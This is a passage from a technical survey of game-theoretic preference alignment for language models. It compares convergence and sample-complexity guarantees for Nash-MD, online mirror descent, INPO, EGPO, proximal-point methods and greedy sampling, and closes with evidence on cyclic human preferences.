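Game theorists have long dealt with this by averaging. In fictitious play (1951), each new policy is a best response to the uniform mixture of all earlier ones, and the mixture converges to an equilibrium even if the individual policies keep circling. The same is true of no-regret algorithms, whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. But averaging doesn't work for every loop. With majorities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the greedy method without a penalty still visits the three responses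 equally often, while the original equilibrium gives y3 three fifths of the time.

An average of policies takes a lot of storage when each policy is a large model. To sample from the mixture of 1,000 policies, we must store all of them, pick one at random and generate the response with it. If each model has 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, storing them takes 14 terabytes. Averaging the parameters produces a single model, but its output distribution is not the average of the 1,000 distributions. Munos and colleagues tried a moving average of parameters, which they describe as a first-order approximation to the mixture.

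Researchers therefore look for last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium and developers can discard the earlier ones.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence for an algorithm they call Nash-MD. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a policy while penalising its distance from some starting point.) Each step first forms a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies:

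m(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).

In terms of log-probabilities, this is a weighted average with weight ητ on the reference policy. Next, the algorithm calculates how often each response beats the mixture, and moves the mixture towards the winners:

π_next(y) ∝ m(y) exp(η P(y≻m)).

The new policy maximises η P(π≻m) − KL(π, m). The algorithm then repeats both operations from this policy. It needs to store only the current and reference policies.

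In the cycle with π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), τ = 0.1 and η = 1, the algorithm starts from the reference policy, so the first mixture is also the reference policy. The three responses win against it 53%, 42% and 55% of the time. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its win rate and rescaling gives (0.62, 0.28, 0.10). The next mixture takes a tenth of each log-probability from the reference policy and the rest from the new policy, and the update repeats. If η stays at 1, the policy settles at about (0.61, 0.16, 0.22), close to π* = (0.60, 0.17, 0.22). A constant η leaves a small error because the final policy is a best response to the mixture rather than to itself. To remove the error, η has to shrink over time.

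With η = 2/(τ(t+2)) at step t, Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

Their proof tracks the divergence of π* from the current policy through the two operations. The mixing operation satisfies

KL(π*, m) ≤ (1−ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + ητ KL(π*, π_ref) − ητ KL(m, π_ref).

The improvement operation satisfies

KL(π*, π_next) ≤ KL(π*, m) + η[1/2 − P(π*≻m)] + 2η².

When we add these, the win rate and the two divergences from the reference policy combine into the payoff of the regularised game:

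KL(π*, π_next) ≤ (1−ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + η[1/2 − J(π*, m)] + 2η².

Since π* guarantees a payoff of at least 1/2 against every opponent, the middle term cannot be positive. Dropping it leaves a contraction by a factor of 1−ητ plus an error of 2η². Induction on t with a decreasing η then gives the bound. The proof also explains the unusual choice of m as the opponent. Mixing produces the term −ητ KL(m, π_ref), which is the penalty of an opponent that plays m, so the terms combine into J only if the policy plays against m.

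The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text, but it depends heavily on τ. At τ = 0.008, 8/τ² is 125,000, so the bound takes about 125,000 steps to fall to 1 nat. This is a worst-case bound, and part of its size comes from a loose estimate. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma lets us replace 2η² with η²/8. The same induction then gives a bound 16 times smaller, which reaches 1 nat after about 7,800 steps. Either bound can be far from what happens in a particular game. In the cycle at τ = 0.1, the divergence of π* from the reference policy, where training starts, is only 0.09 nats, but the published bound takes about 9,200 steps to fall that far.

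### Online mirror descent

Online mirror descent is older and differs from Nash-MD in one place. The policy still moves from the mixture m, but its opponent is the current policy:

π_next(y) ∝ m(y) exp(η P(y≻π_t)).

If this policy stops changing, it equals π* for any η. When ητ = 1, the mixture is the reference policy and the update becomes the greedy best response, so online mirror descent is a version of plain self-play with smaller steps. Near the equilibrium of the uniform cycle with τ = 0.02, the policy spirals inwards if η is below about 4.1, whereas the greedy method corresponds to η = 50.

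The standard theory shows only that the average of the policies converges. Shani and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence for the same update in 2024, but, as Munos and colleagues point out, the speed in their result depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. For long texts that probability is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid this dependence by assuming that |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| never exceeds some number B during training. With C as the larger of Bτ and 1, they prove

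KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T+1)).

Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this assumption. For exact updates that start from the reference policy, the assumption follows from the update rule. The gap between the largest and smallest log-ratio starts at zero. Each step multiplies the gap by 1−ητ and adds at most η, because win rates differ by at most 1. The gap therefore never exceeds 1/τ, so we can take B = 1/τ and C = 1. The objection still applies to neural networks, whose updates are not exact.

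### Turning the update into a regression

Both algorithms require a normalising constant that nobody can compute for text. The IPO loss avoids it by comparing responses in pairs. In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues studied an online version of IPO, in which the current policy supplies some of the responses. If the current policy is also the opponent, its solution is π*.

Zhou and colleagues show that gradient descent on this loss can reproduce online mirror descent exactly. Write θ(y) for the logit of response y, suppose there are n responses, and draw the pairs uniformly. While taking the gradient, treat the opponent as fixed. Apart from a constant shared by all responses, the gradient for y is then

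(4/n)[θ(y) − θ_ref(y) − P(y≻π_t)/τ].

A gradient step of size ητn/4 gives the new logit

(1−ητ)θ(y) + ητ[θ_ref(y) + P(y≻π_t)/τ],

and these are the logits of the online mirror descent update. We don't need exact win rates either. Suppose an annotator compares each response in the pair with a third response drawn from π_t, and we use the two verdicts, recorded as 0 or 1, in place of the win rates. The win rates enter the gradient linearly, so its expected value stays the same.

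Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, also uses a squared loss but needs only one comparison per pair. Both responses come from π_t, so each is a random opponent for the other, and the verdict between them is a one-sample estimate of their win rates against π_t. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, the loss is the square of

log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − ητ log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − (1−ητ) log(π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)) − η/2.

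The online mirror descent update is the only minimiser of this loss when the loss is averaged over all pairs and verdicts. INPO must minimise the loss in each round before collecting new pairs, so it runs one optimisation inside another. In practice developers take a limited number of gradient steps per round, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the resulting errors can accumulate across rounds.

### Looking one step ahead

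Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), introduced by Zhou and colleagues, evaluates the win rates twice per update. It takes an ordinary online mirror descent step from π_t to get a temporary policy, then repeats the step from π_t using win rates against that temporary policy. The temporary policy approximates the opponent's next policy, so using it counteracts the circling. In the uniform cycle without a penalty, an ordinary step with η = 1 increases a small deviation from the equilibrium by about 0.5%, while an extragradient step reduces it by about 0.5%.

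Convergence is now linear, which means that the error shrinks by a constant factor at every step:

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ (1−ητ)^T KL(π*, π_start).

But the theorem requires η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1). With three responses and τ = 0.1, the bound falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 71 steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token responses, and the same reduction takes about 50 billion steps. A linear convergence guarantee can therefore be much weaker than the bound for Nash-MD.

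In simulations with exact updates, Zhou and colleagues found the predicted linear convergence. EGPO's advantage was largest at τ = 0.01, the smallest value they plotted. At larger τ, online mirror descent did about as well. Nash-MD with a constant η levelled off at a larger error, as its theory predicts.

The proximal-point method goes further than EGPO and responds to the next policy itself. Each step solves the regularised game with an extra penalty of 1/η per nat for moving away from π_t, charged to both players. The game's symmetry makes the convergence proof short. By the lemma on how much a policy loses by differing from the optimum of a penalised problem,

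(τ + 1/η) KL(π*, π_next) = 1/2 − J(π*, π_next) + (1/η)[KL(π*, π_t) − KL(π_next, π_t)].

The difference 1/2 − J(π*, π_next) is never positive, so every step divides KL(π*, π_t) by at least 1 + ητ. This holds for any η and any number of responses. However, each step requires solving another game of the original kind, though a larger extra penalty makes that game easier to solve. Practical methods solve it approximately. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives high-probability last-iterate guarantees for online IPO when the policy has parameters instead of a table of probabilities.

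### Rates that depend on the preferences

These bounds apply equally to all preferences, although cyclic preferences are harder to solve than ones that nearly follow a reward. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, June 2026) proved a rate that reflects this difference. For any set of scores R(y), consider the largest discrepancy between (P(y≻y') − 1/2)/τ and R(y) − R(y') over all pairs of responses. Let S be the smallest value of this discrepancy over all choices of scores. S is zero if differences in score reproduce the preferences exactly.

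In each step of the algorithm, the opponent plays a best response to the current policy. The policy then responds to that opponent, with an extra penalty of τ/h per nat of divergence from the current policy. If h is at most 1/S², each step divides KL(π*, π_t) by at least 1 + h.

In the three-annotator cycle, S is 1/(6τ), so at τ = 0.1 each step can reduce the divergence by 26%. For three responses whose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards 0, 1 and 2, S is only 0.027/τ, so at the same τ each step can reduce the divergence by about 93%. S is still positive in this case because the logistic function is curved.

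Koriyama and Liang also prove that the plain greedy method converges whenever S is below 1. This covers the Bradley–Terry example for τ above 0.027 and the cycle for τ above 1/6. The condition is not necessary, since on the cycle with a uniform reference policy the greedy method settles near the equilibrium for any τ above 0.096. If S is small, the early steps give most of the benefit. The first greedy step gives the solution for a reward equal to each response's win rate against the reference policy, and the second includes the leading correction for cycles.

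A developer has to know S to choose the best h. S is hard to calculate exactly, but checking triples of responses for cycles estimates it to within a factor of three. The general method also needs samples from a geometric mixture of policies, as Nash-MD does.

The table compares the guarantees for a fixed reference policy. D is KL(π*, π_start), and n is the number of responses. The last column gives the number of steps that guarantees a divergence of at most 1 nat when τ = 0.008 and the starting policy is the reference policy, which makes D at most 62.5.

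| Method | Opponent | Bound on KL(π*, π_T) | Main conditions | Steps to 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference policies | 8/(τ²(T+1)) | η shrinks over time | 125,000 |
| Online mirror descent, INPO | Current policy | 32C²/(τ²(T+1)) | η shrinks, log-ratios stay bounded | 500,000 if C = 1 |
| EGPO | Temporary policy one step ahead | D(1−ητ)^T | η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1) | About 1,000 for each possible response |
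| Exact proximal point | Next policy | D/(1+ητ)^T | Each step solves a game | 6 if η = 1/τ |
| Koriyama and Liang | Best response to current policy | D/(1+h)^T | h ≤ 1/S² | About 16,000 for any preferences |

The step counts compare what researchers have proved, not how fast the algorithms run. A proximal step may cost thousands of ordinary ones.

### The dispute over the target

All these methods are designed to find π*, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. In the cycle with π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and τ = 0.1, y3 beats π* 57% of the time. Two papers from 2024, *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues) and *COMAL* (Liu and colleagues), treat this as a defect. Both solve a series of regularised games, using the solution of each game as the reference policy for the next.

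The procedure is the proximal-point method applied to the original game. If π_0 is any original equilibrium, each round satisfies

KL(π_0, π_new) ≤ KL(π_0, π_old) − KL(π_new, π_old).

The policy therefore keeps getting closer to every original equilibrium, and it can stop moving only at one of them. With τ = 0.1 in the cycle, the policy after each of the first three rounds is (0.60, 0.17, 0.22), (0.45, 0.17, 0.38) and (0.31, 0.22, 0.46). The divergence of the uniform equilibrium from the policy falls from 0.24 nats at the start to 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04.

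Papers differ on how fast this procedure converges. Zhou and colleagues list Magnetic Preference Optimization as eventually reaching the original equilibrium, but give no rate. The later *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reaches a duality gap of δ in about 1/δ² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. EGPO needs only about 1/δ steps and keeps the reference policy fixed. To do this, EGPO solves one game with a very small τ and a uniform reference policy, which is a poor reference for text.

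Chen and colleagues remove the penalty altogether. They study optimistic multiplicative weights, which resembles EGPO with τ = 0 but reuses the previous temporary policy as the opponent when it computes the next one. They prove that if some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, the current policy converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game after a burn-in period. An earlier result by Wei and colleagues required a unique equilibrium, and its constants grew exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability fell. The constants in the new bound grow only polynomially.

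The full-support condition is still restrictive, because it requires the equilibrium to tie exactly with every response. It fails if any response loses to all the others, as gibberish might, or beats all the others (a Condorcet winner). It also fails for almost every choice of preferences when the number of responses is even. The polynomial also grows quickly, since the bound on the burn-in period has the sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability in its denominator. With 1,000 responses, that probability is at most 0.001, so this factor is at least 10^18. Chen and colleagues say their bounds are probably not tight.

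This method can still use the reference policy, π_ref, as its starting point. Chen and colleagues show that the algorithm moves towards the original equilibrium nearest to its starting policy, measured by the same KL divergence that selects the limit of π* as τ approaches zero. Starting from π_ref therefore leads to that limit.

Some papers that update the reference policy each round describe the difference between π* and the original equilibrium as an unavoidable bias. This is right if the original equilibrium is the goal, but the penalty also limits the damage from a faulty preference model, and each update weakens that protection. With τ = 0.1, one round can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(10), and three rounds by at most exp(30), or about 10 trillion. Stopping after a few rounds therefore has much the same effect as choosing a lower τ. When there are only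 two responses, k rounds with penalty weight τ give exactly the same policy as one round with τ/k.

A fixed reference policy is therefore easiest to justify when P is a fitted model, because we have no particular reason to want the original equilibrium of a faulty model. Moving the reference is easier to justify when people judge every new response directly. Even then, a fixed reference keeps the policy from switching completely whenever a narrow majority changes sides.

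### What language-model training does not satisfy

The proofs assume exact preferences, a table of probabilities and exact updates, and training a language model satisfies none of these conditions.

Zhou and colleagues allow random errors in the win rates. Errors with variance σ² add a term of 4σ² log(3n)/τ to their bound for EGPO. A single yes-or-no verdict has σ² of up to 1/4, so with three responses and τ = 0.1, the extra term can be about 22 nats. Reducing it to 0.1 would then require averaging about 220 verdicts per response at every evaluation. The theorem also assumes that the errors average to zero. If a preference model consistently favours long answers, its errors don't average to zero, and the algorithm approaches the equilibrium of the wrong game.

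If a policy is stored as a table, an algorithm can change the probability of one response and only rescale the others. In a neural network, an update that improves one response can make another worse. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* is unusual in proving convergence for parametrised policies.

Exact updates are impractical for language models, partly because of the sampling they require. Nash-MD needs responses sampled from the geometric mixture m, but a language model generates one token at a time. Munos and colleagues therefore mix the two models' logits at each token, which they note is not the same as sampling from m. Mixing this way normalises each token's distribution separately, without accounting for how likely the two models are to agree on the rest of the response. They leave the size of the difference to future work. EGPO needs pairs of responses drawn uniformly,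 which for text would be meaningless strings. Zhou and colleagues instead use responses from the current policy, sampled at a high temperature from the ten most likely tokens at each position.

Incomplete optimisation can matter even in small games. Chen and colleagues tested several algorithms on artificial games, with 10 responses when the policies were tables and 100 when they were neural networks. The three algorithms that needed an inner optimisation, including Magnetic Preference Optimization, failed to converge with 10 inner steps per round, despite an extensive search over settings. They already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the single-step methods, so more inner steps were not practical. Optimistic multiplicative weights converged linearly in every game with tables and did best with neural networks, but Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test it on a language model.

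## Proofs about learning the equilibrium from data

The learner must estimate P from a finite number of comparisons and then find a policy. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses y and y', and one labeller's choice, which is a random draw that favours y with probability P(y≻y'). Most proofs about this problem assume that the learner can solve the regularised game exactly for any preference function, and establish how many comparisons it needs.

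### The learning goal

Ye and colleagues look for a policy π̂ with

1/2 − min over π' of J(π̂, π') ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the single-policy duality gap, which is the max-player's shortfall against its worst opponent. J uses the true preferences, so solving the estimated game exactly does not guarantee a small shortfall.

The learner starts with N candidate preference functions, one of which is the true P. For a neural network, log N is replaced by a measure of how varied the network's possible functions are. If no candidate matches the labellers' preferences, more data will not remove the resulting error.

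### Why solving the estimated game can fail

The obvious method is to pick the candidate preference function that makes the recorded verdicts most likely and compute its equilibrium. Suppose the reference policy gives response A 99% of the time and response C 1%, 90% of labellers prefer A to C, and τ is 0.1. Fifty pairs drawn from the reference policy contain, on average, one comparison of A with C. If C wins it, the best-fitting preference function has C beating A every time. C's estimated win rate is then 0.5 higher than A's against any opponent, so the equilibrium multiplies the odds of C by exp(0.5/τ), about 148, and gives C 60% of the time. This policy beats the reference policy 80% of the time according to the estimate, but real labellers prefer it only 26% of the time, and its shortfall is 0.45.

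If A had won that comparison, the same method would have made C even rarer, with almost no loss. The optimisation amplifies errors that favour a response and suppresses the others, so the errors do not average out.

### The pessimistic method

In Ye and colleagues' cautious alternative, described earlier, the opponent also chooses the preference function, from a collection that the data have not ruled out. For each recorded pair, the learner squares the difference between the candidate's prediction and that of the best-fitting function. The candidate stays in the collection if the squares add up to at most log(N/δ), where δ is the probability of failure that the developer will accept.

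With a million candidates and δ = 5%, the threshold is 16.8. The single comparison of A with C adds at most 1 to the total, so the data cannot exclude any value of P(C≻A). If the candidates cover all these values, the pessimistic policy gives C about 9% of the time. It gives C more often than the reference policy does because C might be better, and an opponent could then exploit a policy that almost never gives it. The shortfall is at most 0.06 whatever labellers prefer.

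Ye and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall after n comparisons is at most

4 √(2 log(N/δ)) √(C/n),

where C now stands for the coverage coefficient, explained below. The proof is short. The collection contains the true P with high probability, so the worst-case payoff of π̂ over the collection is no higher than the payoff it really guarantees. The learner chose π̂ to maximise this worst case, so π̂ does at least as well on it as π*. The shortfall of π̂ is therefore at most 1/2 minus the worst-case payoff of π*, and this difference is at most an error in predicting how often π* beats one particular opponent. The data therefore have to be informative about π*, but not about whichever policy the algorithm happens to produce.

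With a million candidates, δ = 5% and a coverage coefficient of 1, reaching a shortfall of 0.05 requires about 215,000 comparisons. Halving the shortfall requires four times as many.

The pessimistic policy is also hard to compute. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, study the same kind of worst case over all preference functions within a KL distance ρ of an estimate. Once we substitute the opponent's best response, finding the worst preference function means minimising a concave function over a convex set, which is NP-hard in general. When the opponent also controls the preferences, the game is no longer concave-convex, so the usual uniqueness proof doesn't apply.

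Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve an easier game whose four players are two policies, a preference function, and a variable that sets the penalty for departing from the estimate. Apart from a small truncation error, the value of this game is never above that of the original problem and is at most ρ/(4τ) below it, if the lower bound on the penalty is the smallest their proof allows. At τ = 0.1, the maximum gap is 2.5ρ.

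### Whether the data cover the equilibrium

The coverage coefficient measures how badly an error that is small on the data can mislead the learner about π*. It is based on a ratio that compares a candidate preference function with the best-fitting one. The numerator is the squared difference between their predicted win rates for π* against some opponent, and the denominator is their average squared difference on the kinds of pairs in the data. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all candidates and opponents.

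In the example with A and C, only 2% of the pairs drawn from the reference policy contain both responses, but an opponent could give C every time. The coefficient is about 50, so the bound requires about 50 times as many comparisons as it would with a coefficient of 1.

The data must cover π* against every opponent, a condition known as unilateral coverage. Comparisons among the responses that π* usually gives cannot show whether some other response beats them. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Cui and Du that learning a zero-sum game from a fixed dataset requires such coverage.

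Ye and colleagues doubt that language-model data meet the condition. They cite the average probability ratios above exp(25) during RLHF training and their own figure of 456.4 nats between two Gemma models, calculated on 15,000 prompts. They conclude that the coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic cases and that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough to learn the optimal policy.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the two figures measure how differently two policies write, while the coefficient depends on how much the candidate preference functions can disagree about the policies' responses. If labellers choose mainly on a few qualities, such as accuracy and length, comparisons of one model's responses can be informative about another's. The 1/τ limit on log-ratios also means π* can reach a ratio of exp(25) only if τ is 0.04 or less. The distance between the Gemma models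 is the more serious problem, because the data in that case come from a model other than the reference policy.

### Learning online with two different roles

If the developer can ask for new verdicts during training, the learner can choose what to compare. Ye and colleagues work in large batches because updating a language model is expensive. Each round has three steps.

1. The learner fits a preference function to all the verdicts so far. The max-player, which they call the main agent, plays the equilibrium of the game with this function.
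2. The min-player, or enhancer, looks for the policy whose contest with the main agent is most uncertain.
3. The two policies answer the same prompts, and labellers compare their responses.

To measure uncertainty, the learner looks for a candidate function that agrees with the fitted one on past comparisons but predicts a very different win rate for the main agent against the enhancer. The enhancer is chosen to maximise this difference rather than to win, and it is not meant to be deployed.

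Although the game is symmetric, this way of learning it treats the two agents differently. The main agent always uses the best current estimate, so its objective needs no exploration bonus. Ye and colleagues found this division helpful when they turned the theory into a practical algorithm. In the example with A and C, the misled main agent gives C 60% of the time, and the most uncertain opponent almost always gives A. About 60% of the next batch therefore compares A with C, against 2% when both responses come from the reference policy, so the new data would soon correct the mistake.

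The guarantee depends on the eluder coefficient, which limits how often a model that fits the earlier comparisons can still predict new ones badly. Each round contributes the square of the enhancer's uncertainty score, capped at 1, and the coefficient is the largest total that any sequence of policies could produce over T rounds. When preferences depend linearly on d unknown parameters, the coefficient grows roughly as d log T.

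If T is at least twice the coefficient, the average squared score is at most 1/2, so the squared score is at most 1/2 in at least one round. The enhancer chose the opponent with the greatest uncertainty in that round, so the uncertainty about every other opponent was no greater. With batches of 18T log(2TN/δ)/ε² comparisons, the main agent's policy in that round is therefore ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ.

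For T = 20, a million candidates, δ = 5% and ε = 0.05, each batch contains about 3 million comparisons, or 59 million in all. At these values, the online bound is lower than the offline one only if the coverage coefficient exceeds about 270. The theorem does not identify which round is good, so the algorithm has to choose among the T policies with separate validation data.

This version gives no guarantee for the enhancer's policy. Ye and colleagues also describe a variant that restricts the enhancer to policies close to the main agent's policy in KL divergence. The permitted set always includes the best response to the main agent, and in this variant the enhancer also converges to π*.

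### Regret of the max-player

Later work mostly measures online learning by regret, the sum of the max-player's shortfalls over T rounds. If the shortfall in round t is about 1/√t, the regret after a million rounds is about 2,000. If it is about 1/t, the regret is about 14, because the sum grows only as log T. Regret does not include the min-player's performance, so the min-player can explore without adding to the regret, although labellers still have to read its responses.

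According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the online theorem of Ye and colleagues implies regret of order √T. Games without a penalty typically have this rate too. The penalty should allow a better rate, because small errors in the preferences then do very little harm.

In the earlier two-response example, 70% of labellers prefer A to B and τ is 0.1. If the learner estimates 72%, its policy gives A 90% of the time instead of 88%, and the shortfall is 0.0002. An estimate of 74% doubles the error and nearly quadruples the shortfall, to 0.0007. Without a penalty, a small error can switch the policy completely. If 51% prefer A and the learner estimates 49%, it always gives B and loses one percentage point.

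### The bilinear preference model

In February 2026, Lee and colleagues proved that the shortfall is bounded by the squared estimation error for any strongly convex penalty, under what they call the generalised bilinear preference model. The model describes each response by a list of d numbers, φ(y), and sets

P(y≻y') = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y')).

The link function μ, such as the logistic function, turns a score into a probability. The learner knows φ and μ, but not the d × d matrix Θ. This matrix is skew-symmetric (transposing it flips the sign of every entry), so swapping the two responses flips the sign of the score, and the two probabilities add up to 1.

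Two numbers per response are enough to represent the three-annotator cycle. If y1, y2 and y3 are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the score is 0.8 times the sine of the angle from one response to the next, then under the logistic link each response beats the next with probability 2/3. Two numbers per response can also represent the Bradley–Terry model, with the response's reward as one number and a constant as the other.

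### Why the shortfall depends on the squared error

The argument is simplest for one prompt and the KL penalty. Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the estimated game and π̃ its worst opponent under the true preferences. Let e be the largest error in the estimated win rate of π̂ against any single response.

1. In the estimated game, π̂ has a payoff of at least 1/2 against every opponent, including π̃. Its true payoff against π̃ is 1/2 minus the shortfall. The penalties are the same in both games, so the shortfall is at most the error in the estimated win rate of π̂ against π̃.
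2. The estimate cannot be wrong about π̂ against itself, because both the true and the estimated win rates are exactly 1/2. The error against π̃ can therefore come only from the differences between π̃ and π̂. If D is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, the error is at most eD.
3. The shortfall equals τ KL(π̂, π̃), which by Pinsker's inequality is at least τD²/2. A distant opponent can be the best response only if it exploits π̂ by a large amount.
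4. Steps 1 and 2 give a shortfall of at most eD, and step 3 gives D ≤ √(2 × shortfall/τ). Combining them, the shortfall is at most 2e²/τ.

Only the third step uses the penalty, and any strongly convex penalty gives an inequality of the same form. Earlier proofs relied on the exponential formula for the best response, which is specific to the KL divergence. In the bilinear model, the error in Θ replaces e, and the curvature of the link function adds a term that is already squared. With a logistic link and the KL penalty, Lee and colleagues' bound is the average squared error multiplied by (1 + 1/(2τ))/4, which is 1.5 at τ = 0.1 and about 13 at τ = 0.01.

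When the policies are tables, Step 1 alone bounds the shortfall by e, since the error against π̃ is an average of errors against single responses. The squared bound 2e²/τ is smaller only when e is below τ/2. At τ = 0.008, e must be below 0.004, and estimating one win rate with a standard error that small takes about 16,000 comparisons. A weaker penalty requires more comparisons before the squared bound becomes the smaller one.

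### The price of logarithmic regret

To turn the squared-error bound into a regret bound, Lee and colleagues let the max-player play the equilibrium of the current estimate while the min-player follows a fixed exploration policy. They assume feature coverage, meaning that the exploration policy produces responses whose features vary in every direction. C_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ, measures the variation in the least covered direction and is at most 1/d. They suggest that sampling from several language models, or at several temperatures, may provide enough variety.

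The error in Θ then shrinks quickly enough for the regret to be at most of order

(1/τ)(d⁴/C_min)(log T)².

This bound is polylogarithmic, meaning that it grows only as a power of log T. It becomes useless as τ approaches zero, but a second bound, of order (d²/√C_min)√T log T, remains useful because it does not contain τ.

The first bound grows steeply with d. With ten features, C_min = 0.1, τ = 0.1 and a million rounds, it is about 190 million before constant factors, yet the regret cannot exceed one million, because each round adds at most 1. The theorem describes how regret grows in very long runs but gives little information about runs of practical length.

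For problems with many features, Lee and colleagues analyse a second algorithm that explores for a fixed period and then commits to one policy. It is designed for Θ of low rank (at most 2r) and has regret of order √(rT/τ)/C_min². This bound removes the explicit powers of d, but 1/C_min² is still at least d², and the regret is no longer polylogarithmic.

### Earlier results specific to the KL penalty

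Wu and colleagues had already proved logarithmic regret for general preferences in October 2025, without assuming feature coverage. In their algorithm, one response comes from the equilibrium of the current estimate and the other from the reference policy. They call this greedy sampling because it uses the estimate directly, without pessimism or an enhancer. It works because every possible equilibrium gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/τ) of the reference policy's, so comparisons with the reference policy are informative about all of them. Without the KL penalty, the best policy might depend entirely on a response the learner has hardly tried.

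Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling in simulations with six possible responses and τ = 1. Its regret grew about as fast as that of methods with extra exploration, but was slightly higher in long runs.

Their bound contains the factor exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Lee and colleagues restate the factor as exp(9/τ), which is about 10^39 at the same τ. Their own bound replaces the exponential with a factor of 1/τ but assumes feature coverage. The exponential factor is tolerable when τ is near 1, while Lee and colleagues' bound suits a weaker penalty and a small number of well-covered features.

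Lee and colleagues report that a 2025 result by Nayak and colleagues for KL-regularised games likewise combines a logarithmic bound for stronger penalties with a √T bound for weaker ones. *Incentivize without Bonus* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which they also cite, has regret of order d√T for two-player games, so it is not a fast-rate result. Its contribution is a different way to explore, in which the learner fits the payoffs to the data but favours estimates under which each player could gain a lot by changing policy, and then collects data on those changes. Yang and colleagues describe their method as "agnostic to the power of KL regularization" and say that the penalty mainly makes the game easier to compute.

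### Fast rates from a fixed dataset

For the offline setting, Zhang and colleagues proved in April 2026 that simply fitting the payoffs by least squares and solving the estimated game gives a shortfall of order 1/n under unilateral coverage. They show that the distance between the estimated and true equilibria is at most proportional to 1/τ times the largest error in any response's payoff against π*. As in the proof by Lee and colleagues, errors in the two directions of a comparison cancel, so the data need not cover the learned policy.

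They say their guarantee is, to their knowledge, the first for these games that doesn't use pessimism, but Wu and colleagues had an offline result of the same order six months earlier. The improvement is in the dependence on τ. The table omits logarithms, coverage terms and all constants except those in Wu and colleagues' offline bound.

| Result | Growth | Factor from τ | Factor at τ = 0.1 | Coverage needed |
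|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, online | log T | exp(1/τ) | 22,000 | None |
| Wu and colleagues, offline | 1/n | About (32/τ³) exp(8/τ) | 2 × 10^39 | Reference policy |
| Lee and colleagues, online | (log T)² | 1/τ | 10 | Every feature direction |
| Zhang and colleagues, offline | 1/n | 1/τ + 1/τ³ | 1,010 | π* against every opponent |

A bound with a 1/n rate can require more comparisons than one with a 1/√n rate. With τ = 1, a million candidates, δ = 5% and data from the reference policy, the offline theorem of Wu and colleagues, which has the 1/n rate, requires about 32 million comparisons for a shortfall of 0.05. The 1/√n bound of Ye and colleagues requires fewer unless its coverage coefficient exceeds about 150. At τ = 0.1, the exponential factor in the 1/n bound makes it useless.

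Zhang and colleagues also drop the assumption that the learner can solve the estimated game exactly. Running T steps of online mirror descent on the estimated game adds an error of order 1/(τ√T), and they prove, rather than assume, that the log-ratios stay bounded during these steps. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) extends the 1/n rate to Nash equilibria of games that are not zero-sum. It attributes this rate to the players randomising independently, and obtains only 1/√n for equilibria in which their choices may be correlated.

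These results guarantee that the method without pessimism does well once the estimate is accurate on every comparison that matters. They are consistent with the example in which one lucky verdict raised C from 1% to 60%, because with fifty pairs, only one of them informative, the bounds don't rule out any outcome. A developer with many well-spread comparisons and a fairly large τ can reasonably solve the estimated game directly, while one with sparse data still has a reason to use pessimism or collect more verdicts.

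## Observed preferences: cycles and the accuracy of preference models

The preference game is most useful when no single score can represent people's preferences. To find out how often this happens, some researchers count cycles in the choices of people or language models. Others train a pairwise preference model and a Bradley–Terry reward model on the same comparisons and check which predicts new choices better.

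### Cycles in one person's choices

Ye and colleagues cite evidence of intransitive human choice as a reason to drop the Bradley–Terry model. Munos and colleagues are more cautious and describe intransitivity as a subject of long-standing research.

In 1954, Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A is better than B on two of the three qualities, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two. Seventeen students chose A over B, B over C and C over A, and none chose the opposite cycle.

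All 17 cycles in May's data ran in the same direction, which is hard to explain as Bradley–Terry noise. If each student had fixed Bradley–Terry rewards and made random errors, the two directions would be equally likely, and all 17 cycles would run the same way in only about one in 65,000 such surveys. However, the data do not rule out people who switch between consistent rankings. If each student judged each pair by one quality picked at random, and each quality gave a consistent ranking, the cycle May observed would be eight times as common as its reverse, and all 17 cycles would run in that direction about 13% of the time.

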